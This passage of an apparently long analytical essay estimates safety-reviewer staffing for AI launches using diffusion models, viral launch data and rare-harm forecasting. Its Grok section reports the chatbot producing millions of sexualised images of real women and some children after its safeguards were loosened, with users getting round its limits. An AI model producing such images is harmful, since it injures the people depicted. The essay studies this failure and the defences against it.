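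In the running example, an early fit with those errors would give a ceiling of 22.4 million instead of 28 million, p of 0.024 and q of 0.494. It would predict that new adopters peak at 3.0 million a year, 5.8 years after launch, which is close to the true peak of 3.1 million a year at 6.2 years because the errors in m and q largely cancel out. The predicted final number of users would still be too low, so if everyone stays, the company would plan for 1,867 reviewers when it will need 2,334. An early fit that shows the product levelling off soon is therefore weak evidence that it will.

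Making the model more flexible doesn't solve this. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters, the estimates drifted more as new data arrived. They concluded that the problem was large enough to make long-term uses of such models problematic.

### Why hits are hard to predict

A better model might reduce these errors, but some of the uncertainty may come from the way people influence each other. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds invited about 14,000 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers split the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where each visitor could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

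Which of the 48 songs became hits varied from world to world. "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see the download counts, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. A company launches its product only once, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes. If the experiment carries over to AI products, testing how much people like an assistant would rule out some outcomes but still leave a wide range. Songs cost nothing to try and have no lasting usefulness, so the effect is probably weaker for a tool that people rely on at work.

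Watts returned to the question in 2016 with Travis Martin and other colleagues in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using extensive data on the users, the content and past performance. Their best models explained less than half the variation. In simulations, much better prediction was possible only if the forecaster knew the quality of each item almost perfectly, and a small error in that knowledge considerably lowered the achievable accuracy. Before launch, a company knows much less about its users than these researchers knew about Twitter's.

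A model can also fit the past well and predict the future badly. In 2014 John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler adapted an epidemic model to social networks, in which people "catch" the habit of leaving from others who have left. It fitted the rise and fall of Google searches for MySpace. Applied to searches for Facebook, it predicted that the site would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Facebook passed 2 billion monthly users in 2017. The forecast relied on a single analogy and used searches to estimate use, although people who open an app every day have little reason to search for its name.

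### Adoption and active use of generative AI

Recent studies of how people took up AI systems like ChatGPT show that the adoption curve depends heavily on who is adopting. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at an American liberal arts college about when they started using generative AI for their studies. Adoption grew from 9% before spring 2023 to 83% in autumn 2024. A national survey cited in the same paper found 45% adoption among American adults aged 18 to 64 two years after ChatGPT's release. If a company's early testers resemble students, their adoption curve will be a poor predictor of the public's.

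The college figures also don't look like a Bass curve. From the shares in the paper, about 21% of students had adopted by the middle of 2023, 37% by that autumn, 57% by spring 2024 and 83% by autumn 2024. The increases were about 16, 20 and 26 percentage points, so adoption was still speeding up well after half the students had joined. In the Bass model, new adoption always peaks before the halfway point. The dates rely on students' memories, and the summer holiday makes the periods unequal, so this isn't strong evidence against the model. But anyone who fitted a Bass curve in spring 2024 would probably have expected a slowdown that autumn.

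A bigger problem for a safety team is that adoption isn't the same as use. The Bass model counts each person once, on the day they start, and the count can never fall. Reviewers' workload comes from the requests people send today. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses records of American households' web browsing, measures adoption and intensity of use separately. A household counts as an adopter if it has ever used ChatGPT, even if it later stopped or switched to another product. Intensity is the number of seconds the household spent on the ChatGPT site in a given period. Diffusion models describe adoption, but intensity is closer to what creates flags.

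Suppose 5 million people try the assistant in the running example in its first month. If a fifth of them become daily users, the company has the 1 million it planned for and needs 84 reviewers. If three fifths do, it needs 250, even though the adoption curve is the same. If everyone tries the assistant once and leaves, the load follows the number of new adopters each day, and the peak-rate formula does apply.

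*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) fitted diffusion curves to 18 months of data on weekly users of an AI document analysis tool among 1,200 employees of a large company. The tool began as a chat window, then became part of the employees' normal software, and finally carried out tasks by itself. Use fell into a trough partway through and then recovered. The Bass model's typical error was more than four times that of the two-component model the paper proposes. The researchers were testing their own model and fitted it to one company's data after the fact, so the result doesn't show that the model could have forecast the trough. The data do show that use can fall, which a curve of cumulative adopters can't show. The last phase also matters for monitoring, because a tool that works by itself can send many more requests without gaining users.

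### Scenarios and updating

Before launch, a company can still use the Bass model to work out what would have to be true for its plan to fail badly. In the running example, a miss ratio of 50 after one year means 50 million daily users. Reaching that number with average p and q requires a ceiling of about 1.4 billion people. With a ceiling of 280 million and average q, it requires p of about 0.16, more than five times the average. A free assistant available worldwide could plausibly meet either condition. A tool for radiologists could meet neither, so its maker can reasonably plan for a narrower range.

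Ideally a forecast would give a probability for each level of adoption at each date, but Goodwin and colleagues' 2014 review found that forecasters rarely, if ever, do this. Running the model with several values of p and m is a simpler substitute that shows how much the number of reviewers needed could vary, though the probabilities remain a matter of judgement.

After launch, the model can be fitted to real data. This takes at least four observations, according to Lilien and colleagues, and a product with weekly figures has those within a month. Sources disagree about how good the resulting forecast is. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* says a few early periods can give a fairly good forecast, and cites video recorders and answering machines as examples. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* says estimates are stable only after both the takeoff and the slowdown have happened,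 and those are the events a planner most wants to predict. The drift that Van den Bulte and Lilien measured supports the second view, at least for the ceiling.

The ceiling matters less for a forecast a few weeks ahead, and frequent refitting can correct errors before they grow. Intel used an extended Bass model that revises its forecast whenever new market information arrives, and *Extending Bass for Improved New Product Forecasting at Intel* reports smaller forecast errors and significant savings. A safety team that refits its forecast this way should fit the curve to daily active users as well as sign-ups. It should also keep the ceiling from its pre-launch scenarios, as Lilien and colleagues recommend, because a ceiling estimated from the first month of data will probably be too low.

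## How large were the surprises at viral and AI launches?

Companies rarely publish what they expected before a launch, but Pokémon GO and ChatGPT are exceptions. Anthropic has also described its growth plan for early 2026, when its existing products grew faster than it had prepared for. The last column of the table applies each miss ratio to the running example, in which the company planned for 84 reviewers.

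| Case | Plan or best guess | Outcome | Miss ratio | Time taken to pass the plan | Reviewers needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon GO, 2016 | Target traffic 1x, worst case 5x | 50x | 50 (10 against the worst case) | 15 minutes | 4,167 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | At most 100,000 users in the first week | 1 million in five days | At least 10 | Less than five days | At least 834 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | 1.78x growth in the quarter (10x a year) | 2.99x (80x a year) | 1.7 | Less than three months | 141 |

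The three ratios measure different things. Pokémon GO's is based on database traffic, ChatGPT's on sign-ups, and Anthropic's on growth in revenue and usage.

### Pokémon GO

Niantic released Pokémon GO in waves from 6 July 2016, running it on Google's cloud servers. Stone (2016) writes in *Bringing Pokémon GO to life on Google Cloud* that Niantic and Google planned for a target level of traffic and a worst case of about five times that, but actual traffic reached 50 times the target. A safety team staffed for that worst case would have had about a tenth of the reviewers it needed.

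At a Google event covered by Data Center Dynamics, Niantic's chief technology officer, Phil Keslin, later described the first day. Niantic had expected Australia and New Zealand to produce 4% of worldwide traffic. After one day, traffic from the two countries had reached 2.5 times the worldwide target, or half the worldwide worst case. That was about 62 times the forecast for those countries. In the running example, the company would have assigned 4 reviewers to the region and needed 209 by the next day.

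The regional ratio of 62 was also a good estimate of the eventual worldwide ratio of 50, and Niantic could have calculated it before the US launch, which was planned for the following day. But the people involved found it hard to believe, and took six hours to realise how wrong the forecast was. The engineering manager then gave a staff meeting a new estimate based on live data, and "all the jaws at the table dropped". Keslin thought the real figure would be three times higher, and traffic exceeded even that.

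Google had provided several times the capacity Niantic asked for, and demand exceeded even that. At one point, about 40 people were on video calls supporting Niantic's four engineers. Stone's article, which promotes Google's service, mentions only briefly that the game failed often in its first weeks and months. The game launched in Japan two weeks after the US, and by then the engineers had added enough servers to handle three times as many new players without incident. The classroom part of Facebook's reviewer training alone takes two weeks, so a company that started recruiting on the day of the US launch would have had few new reviewers ready for Japan.

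### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. That is a miss ratio of 10 for the highest guess, and the ratio for a typical guess would be higher. A bet is weaker evidence than a staffing plan, but it shows what people inside the company thought was possible.

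OpenAI's staff had reasons to expect little from ChatGPT. The company had nearly abandoned the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialised products, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that none of the staff were "that enamored by it". Willison (2025) collected these recollections three years after the launch. John Schulman, who helped make ChatGPT, expected it to gain a following but not to become mainstream.

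According to the account of the betting pool, many employees, including some in safety functions, also didn't realise the launch had happened. This may be a common problem with experimental releases, because a company that considers a product too minor to forecast carefully may also consider it too minor to tell the safety team about.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's miss was much smaller than the headlines suggest. In May 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year and had seen 80-fold growth instead, as VentureBeat reports. The 80 is an annualised figure for the first quarter, meaning the growth that would have resulted if that quarter's pace had lasted a whole year. Taking the fourth root gives the growth within the quarter:

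**planned growth in one quarter = 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78**

**actual growth in one quarter = 80^(1/4) ≈ 2.99**

By the end of March, Anthropic was therefore about 1.7 times as large as planned (2.99 ÷ 1.78). The revenue figures are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's run rate, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Three months of growth would have raised it to $16 billion at the planned rate and $27 billion at the actual rate. VentureBeat gives $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. If the first-quarter pace had continued for a full year, the miss ratio would have reached 8, and the company in the running example would have needed 667 reviewers.

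The press uses "80-fold" to mean different things. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, explains that the figure is annualised, but the headline omits this. Taken literally, the headline would imply a run rate of $720 billion and a miss ratio of 45. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* uses "80-fold" for growth in annualised revenue over two years.

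Accounts of the plan differ too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CEO* (2026) reports that the investor Jordi Visser recalled Amodei saying the company had planned for two- or threefold growth, with tenfold growth as the outlier. If so, the miss ratio at the end of the quarter would rise to between 2.3 and 2.5. Amodei's own public statement is the better evidence, and the miss was far smaller than Niantic's under either version.

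The shortage was partly deliberate. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei explaining that reserving a data centre takes one to two years, and that a company that bought computing power for tenfold growth and got fivefold growth would go bankrupt. He therefore accepted that Anthropic might not be able to serve everyone. The company planned for less demand than it thought possible because buying too much would cost it more than buying too little. This reasoning is harder to justify for safety monitoring, because a shortage of reviewers lets harmful use continue and other people may be hurt, whereas a shortage of computing power makes customers wait.

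Growth then slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, whereas the plan implied growth of 78% a quarter. If the plan had started from the $9 billion run rate, actual revenue was about 1.6 times the planned level in the first quarter, about 2 times in the second and 1.8 times in the third. So the miss stayed close to a factor of two, well below eight. A safety team that had used the 80x figure to plan for the rest of the year would have hired several times too many people.

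Meanwhile, Anthropic had to find more computing power. In May it rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built, because most of the capacity it had ordered elsewhere wasn't due until late 2026 or early 2027. A shortage like this affects the company's classifiers as well as its products.

By October, Anthropic had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze its profit margins if demand slows, since its customers can leave at any time. On 19 November, Amodei said on CNBC that the company's computing needs were difficult to predict (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult*, 2026). Anthropic had years of sales data by then, which the maker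 of a new product doesn't have.

### Launches known only by their outcome

Other companies were surprised by demand but never published a numerical forecast, so their launches have no miss ratios. The launches still show how quickly users can arrive and where they come from.

Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in the United States and over 100 other countries on 5 July 2023. It had 10 million sign-ups in seven hours and 30 million in the first day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta's new Twitter rival app Threads gets tens of millions of sign-ups* (2023). It reached 100 million in five days. People could join with their existing Instagram accounts, which made signing up easy.

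The launch date was also a surprise. Meta released Threads early because its staff saw an opportunity, which left less time for testing (Meta, 2023, *Threads: The inside story of Meta's newest social app*). Meta's server teams had two days' notice, according to a later engineering post (Meta, 2023). A safety team given the same notice couldn't hire or train anyone before launch.

Each new Threads user also caused more work than expected. People could choose to follow everyone they already followed on Instagram, and millions were waiting to follow each celebrity who joined. The number of background jobs was several orders of magnitude higher than Meta had expected. Meta's systems could queue these jobs and run them later, because a delayed notification does little harm. Queuing is riskier for safety monitoring, because delaying the review of a threat can do a lot of harm.

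OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025) reports that the team had expected growth similar to that from its earlier image tool, DALL-E 3. The company planned to open it to paying subscribers first and to free users later that day, but demand from subscribers delayed the free release by two days. Use then surged in India, where celebrities shared pictures of themselves in the style of Studio Ghibli's animated films. On the sixth day after launch, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour. Its first million had taken five days (Fortune, 2025). Most of OpenAI's engineering teams at first thought the metrics were wrong, according to a passage of Orosz's interview quoted by Willison (2025).

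Users made about 700 million images in the first week, or 100 million a day. At the running example's flag rate and review time, that would take 834 reviewers. OpenAI also had to run automated checks on every image as it was drawn, stopping any that broke the rules. During the surge, OpenAI's databases were overloaded, its file storage hit its limits, and its sign-up system came close to failing. Monitoring software that shares such systems with the product could fail when use is highest.

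A surge can also come weeks after launch. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chat app in January 2025, and the app became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store about two and a half weeks later, after the company released a new model, R1. Anyone who judged uptake from the app's first week would have missed the surge.

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched on September 30, 2025, reached a million downloads in five days even though it was invitation-only and limited to iPhones, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot*. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

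### Regional spread

The surges at Pokémon GO's launch and ChatGPT's image launch were largest in places the companies hadn't expected to matter so much, as was Bluesky's surge in Brazil. A worldwide miss ratio can therefore understate the shortage of monitoring capacity in a particular language.

Suppose the company in the running example expects 4% of its flags to be in Hindi and assigns 4 of its 84 reviewers to them. If total use doubles and Hindi speakers account for half of it, the company needs 167 reviewers, 84 of whom must read Hindi. It has half the reviewers it needs overall but less than a twentieth of the Hindi reviewers. Translation software would help with simple cases, though probably less with slang or veiled threats.

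### How long the demand lasted

Use of Threads fell almost as fast as it had grown. Fortune (2023) and Nieman Lab (2023) published estimates of its daily Android users worldwide from the web analytics company Similarweb. The table applies the same decline to the running example, assuming a peak of 5 million daily users, a miss ratio of 5.

| Date | Daily Android users of Threads | Share of peak | Reviewers needed in the example |
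|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | 49.3 million | 100% | 417 |
| 14 July 2023 | 23.6 million | 48% | 200 |
| 7 August 2023 | 10.3 million | 21% | 88 |

After a month, the company would need only four more reviewers than planned. If it had hired 333 more in the first week, most would have had little to do soon after their training. But with 84 reviewers at work and use falling smoothly between the three dates, about 330,000 flags would be waiting on 7 August, and the backlog would keep growing because new flags would still slightly exceed what the team could decide. Temporary reviewers would suit this case better than permanent staff, because the company needs extra people for the surge and the backlog it leaves.

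The real backlog might be smaller, because people also spent less time on Threads. Similarweb estimated that the average American user's time on the app fell from 21 minutes a day to 6 in the first week. If time spent is a good measure of requests, and Android users elsewhere behaved the same way, activity fell by about 86% that week, while the number of users fell by 52%.

Threads started growing again a few months after launch and had passed 175 million monthly users within a year, according to the newsletter interview *Adam Mosseri on the first year of Threads*. This second period of growth was more gradual, so a company in Meta's position would have had time to hire for it.

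Sora's monthly downloads rose from 2.5 million in October 2025 to 3.2 million in November, then fell to 1.2 million by January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. The Android version came out in November, which hid a decline on iPhones, where downloads fell from about 2.7 million by the end of October to 1.9 million in November. Anyone tracking only total downloads would have learned a month late that interest was fading. In March, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the app would close. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, the app was to close in April and the version for outside developers in September, so OpenAI had to keep monitoring Sora's output for months after the app closed.

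The first days after launch gave little sign of which products would last. Sora reached its first million downloads slightly faster than ChatGPT reached its first million users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after launch, but Sora closed about six months after its own launch. A safety team whose product gains a million users in five days knows that it needs more capacity immediately, but not whether it will still need it in six months.

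### Loose counts and missing failures

Public user counts can differ by a factor of nine for the same product. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Sora peaked at about a million users and then fell to around 500,000. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) cites the research company Sensor Tower's estimate of 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. The lower figure may be a daily or weekly count. In the running example, a planner who treated both as daily users would calculate 42 reviewers from the lower figure and 392 from the higher one.

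Even similar-looking figures may not be comparable. OpenAI's chief operating officer said that over 130 million people used ChatGPT's image feature in its first week (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*), while Orosz reports 100 million new users that week. If both figures are right and all the new users made images, more than three quarters of the people who tried the feature were new to ChatGPT, which is hard to believe for a product that already had hundreds of millions of users. For Threads, Sensor Tower estimated 13 million daily users two weeks after the peak (Morris, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg's Threads traffic is now down 70% from its peak*). That fits Similarweb's trend fairly well, so the decline is better established than the exact number of users on any day.

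A more serious problem is that the table of miss ratios includes only successful products. A company whose product sold poorly has little reason to publish its forecast, while Google could use Pokémon GO to advertise its cloud service, and Anthropic was seeking investors when Amodei talked about 80x growth. Some AI companies have also overestimated demand. VentureBeat writes that Colossus 1 had room for Anthropic because xAI's chatbot, Grok, never gained enough users to fill it.

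Sulman Choudhry, OpenAI's head of engineering for ChatGPT, told Orosz that his team had handled dozens of launches in the months before the image feature, some of them very large, and that the image launch was "orders of magnitude larger" than any of them. One launch in several dozen suggests that surprises this large happen roughly a few per cent of the time. But OpenAI was mostly adding features to a product whose traffic it already knew well, so the chance for an entirely new product could be quite different.

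## Does abuse grow in step with the number of users?

Some kinds of abuse grow roughly in step with users, but others can multiply within days while the number of users hardly changes. The running example assumes that the software flags 0.1% of requests however many people use the assistant. Under that assumption, twice as many users produce twice as many flags, so the company only has to forecast uptake. This is a reasonable starting point for problems found in any large population, such as mental distress. It works badly when a new feature or an outside tool makes abuse easier.

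### Turning a constant rate into a head count

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people (Dawn, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, 2025). By February 2026 it had over 900 million weekly users (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). If the share stayed the same, the number of people having such conversations rose to about 1.35 million.

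At 3 minutes per person, checking on 1.2 million people would take 60,000 hours a week, or 2,000 reviewers with 30 productive hours each. The growth to 900 million users would add 250 reviewers. OpenAI seems to have far less capacity than this for reading chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up.

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve and its users' behaviour changes. Its users have changed since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, and that its users have become more global and diverse. A rate measured on one year's users may therefore not hold for the next year's.

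OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. In the running example, that would be 5,000 messages a day, so one type of harm would produce half of all the flags the company planned for.

Any classifier would miss some of those 5,000 messages or flag some harmless ones. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. It then produces 4,500 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct and the company needs 121 reviewers for this harm alone. If the harm became twice as common, the number of flags would rise by only 31%, because most of them are false. False flags come from ordinary use, so they are the part of the workload most likely to grow in step with users.

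OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material have grown much faster than ChatGPT's user base. OpenAI sent 947 reports to the CyberTipline, the American reporting line for child exploitation, in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Because OpenAI used to put several pieces of content in one report, the number of pieces is a fairer comparison. It rose about 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold over a longer period, from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. Better detection could explain some of the difference, since the reports count only what OpenAI finds.

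### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, a social network owned by the same company. People can tag the account in a post and get a public reply. In December 2025, on the 29th according to Newswav, xAI added its image-editing tools to X, so anyone with an account could have a stranger's photograph altered.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The peak was nearly 600,000 images a day. Many of the images showed real women, and some showed children, undressed or in sexual poses.

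The company's first responses came quickly but changed little. On 1 January an xAI employee replied to a complaint by saying that the team was looking into tightening its safeguards (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, CNN). The next day Grok's account posted that "lapses in safeguards" had occurred and that fixes were under way. The chatbot generated this post in reply to users, and it was not a company statement, though some news outlets quoted it, including Deutsche Welle (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). On 3 January Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

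On 8 January X limited image creation on Grok's account to paying users, which cut the number of images significantly. Some reports give the date as 9 January, possibly because of time zones. On 14 January X stopped all users, paying or not, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also promised to block the generation of such images wherever they are illegal.

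These restrictions had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account still made images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the separate Grok app and website still produced sexual images in private. Removal was also slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in one sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

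The number of users grew far less than the number of images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December, according to Sensor Tower figures in the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin). Downloads are a rough guide, because people could use Grok on X without the app. But X was already a very large network, so its number of users can't have increased 14-fold in nine days.

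Imitation probably explains much of the growth. Gold cites researchers at the company Copyleaks, who found that the trend may have started with adult performers making images of themselves for marketing. Others then made images of women who hadn't consented. Because Grok replied in public, each image also showed other users what the feature could do. In Bass model terms, the abuse had its own high rate of imitation, q, which had little to do with how quickly people were adopting Grok.

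If requests per user rose 14-fold in the running example while the number of users stayed at 1 million, the company would have 140,000 flags a day and need 1,167 reviewers instead of 84. Its classifiers would also have to check 14 times as many requests.

### Two counts of the sexualised images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Chance alone would shift that total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for sexualised images of children is less precise because the sample contained only 101 of them. That implies about 23,000 in total,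 with a range from chance alone of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

New York Times reporters estimated that 1.8 million of 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexual images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find images of women and one to judge whether those images were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They called their estimate conservative.

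The different dates explain little of the gap. If 65% of the Times's 4.4 million images were sexualised, the total would still be about 2.9 million. Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. The Times counted only images of women, while CCDH counted men, women and children, and its definition included anyone in swimwear or underwear. Newswav reports that CCDH counted almost 2 million images showing women. If that figure did come from CCDH, the two counts for women are close.

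CCDH didn't look at what users had asked for, so its estimate of 3 million sexualised images includes invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. The number made without someone's consent must therefore be lower.

Other researchers got different shares. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of over 20,000 images, and Gold dates the images to between 25 December and 1 January. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85%, and Futurism describes this as a 24-hour analysis. AI Forensics' sample is the closest to a baseline because it covers several days before Musk's post. It suggests that a large share of Grok's images were sexualised early on, and that the harm grew mainly because people made many more images. But the sample may come mostly from its last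 two days, when the surge had begun, so this is weak evidence.

### A shortage of reviewers or a choice about safeguards

CCDH's estimate works out at about 273,000 sexualised images a day. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each:

**273,000 × 30 seconds = 2,275 hours a day**

**2,275 hours ÷ 6 productive hours ≈ 380 reviewers**

This assumes that software had already picked out exactly the right images. Checking every image Grok posted would take 584 reviewers on an average day and 834 on the peak day.

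The Washington Post reported that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals such as OpenAI had dozens. At 30 seconds an image, three people could check 2,160 images a day, less than 1% of the sexualised ones. But their main job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and X had its own safety staff. According to Gold's sources, X's safety staff had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, and Siddiqui and colleagues' sources said they struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. X's filters mostly looked for child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, so they wouldn't automatically catch a newly altered photograph. In early December, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

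There is stronger evidence that xAI chose weaker safeguards. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the company rolled back limits on sexual material to make Grok more popular, and that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. One worker on the image generator had often seen requests to undress people since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok carried out about 90% of them. Gold's source said Musk was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting shortly before the surge. A former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

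A former engineer, Devin Kim, makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit covered in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Kim claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when hostile users get around its limits, the company fixes the bug immediately. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it removes illegal content and suspends accounts. Neither X nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions, and xAI's only reply to CNN was an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

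Much of the case against xAI comes from former employees, some of them anonymous. Even so, the choice of safeguards probably mattered more than the number of reviewers, because X reduced the abuse mainly by changing what the software would do and for which users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can build software that detects a child in an image and makes the model more cautious, but that such safeguards slow responses, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. These drawbacks give a company trying to gain users a reason to do without the safeguards.

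More staff could still have helped by building those safeguards earlier, and xAI has since advertised new safety jobs, including one for a manager who deals with law enforcement. A permissive policy also makes each review harder. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line has "a more complex problem with more gray areas". A reviewer who can remove any sexual image of a real person needs a few seconds per image. If the rules allow some of these images, the reviewer also has to judge age, consent and local law, which may take far more than 30 seconds.

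### Why small tests miss rare harms

More testing would probably not have prevented the Grok surge, because employees already knew about the problem. Other harms are so rare that a normal-sized test is unlikely to find them.

Suppose the company in the running example sends its assistant 10,000 test requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as plausible until that chance falls below 5%:

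**(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Even after 10,000 tests with no harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers could be as high as 3 in 10,000. The assistant receives 10 million requests a day, so it could produce up to 3,000 harmful answers a day. The last column of the table uses a miss ratio of 50.

| Clean test requests | Highest plausible rate | Harmful answers a day, 10 million requests | Harmful answers a day, 500 million requests |
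|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 | 1,500 |

To be confident of no more than one harmful answer a day, the company would need to run 30 million tests without a harmful answer, or three days of forecast traffic. The formula also assumes that test requests resemble real ones. If testers behave better than the public, even these upper limits would be too low.

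In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to get more information out of each test request. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The team measured that chance, p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. They then looked at how the highest p in a set of requests rises as the set gets larger.

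They found that, on a suitable scale, the riskiest requests lie close to a straight line:

**log(1/n) = a × s + b, where s = −log(−log p)**

Here p is the level that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers estimated a and b from the ten riskiest test requests and extended the line to much larger n.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 10 million about 1 in 6. A product that looks safe in testing could therefore receive a request on its first day that regularly produces a harmful answer.

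The researchers tested the method on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error for a safety team, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

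They also forecast how often requests would have a high chance of a harmful answer when none in the test did. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, compared with several thousand for the simpler method. If the forecast is 100 such requests a day, the actual number could easily be 16 or 600. That is a wide range for staffing, but much narrower than the zero to 3,000 that would be possible after a clean test of 10,000 requests.

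The forecasts depend on only ten data points, so a different set of test requests could give a different answer. The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The running example's 10 million requests a day is already a thousand times the size of a 10,000-request test, and a miss ratio of 50 raises that to 50,000 times. An unexpected surge in users therefore also makes the forecast of rare harms less reliable.

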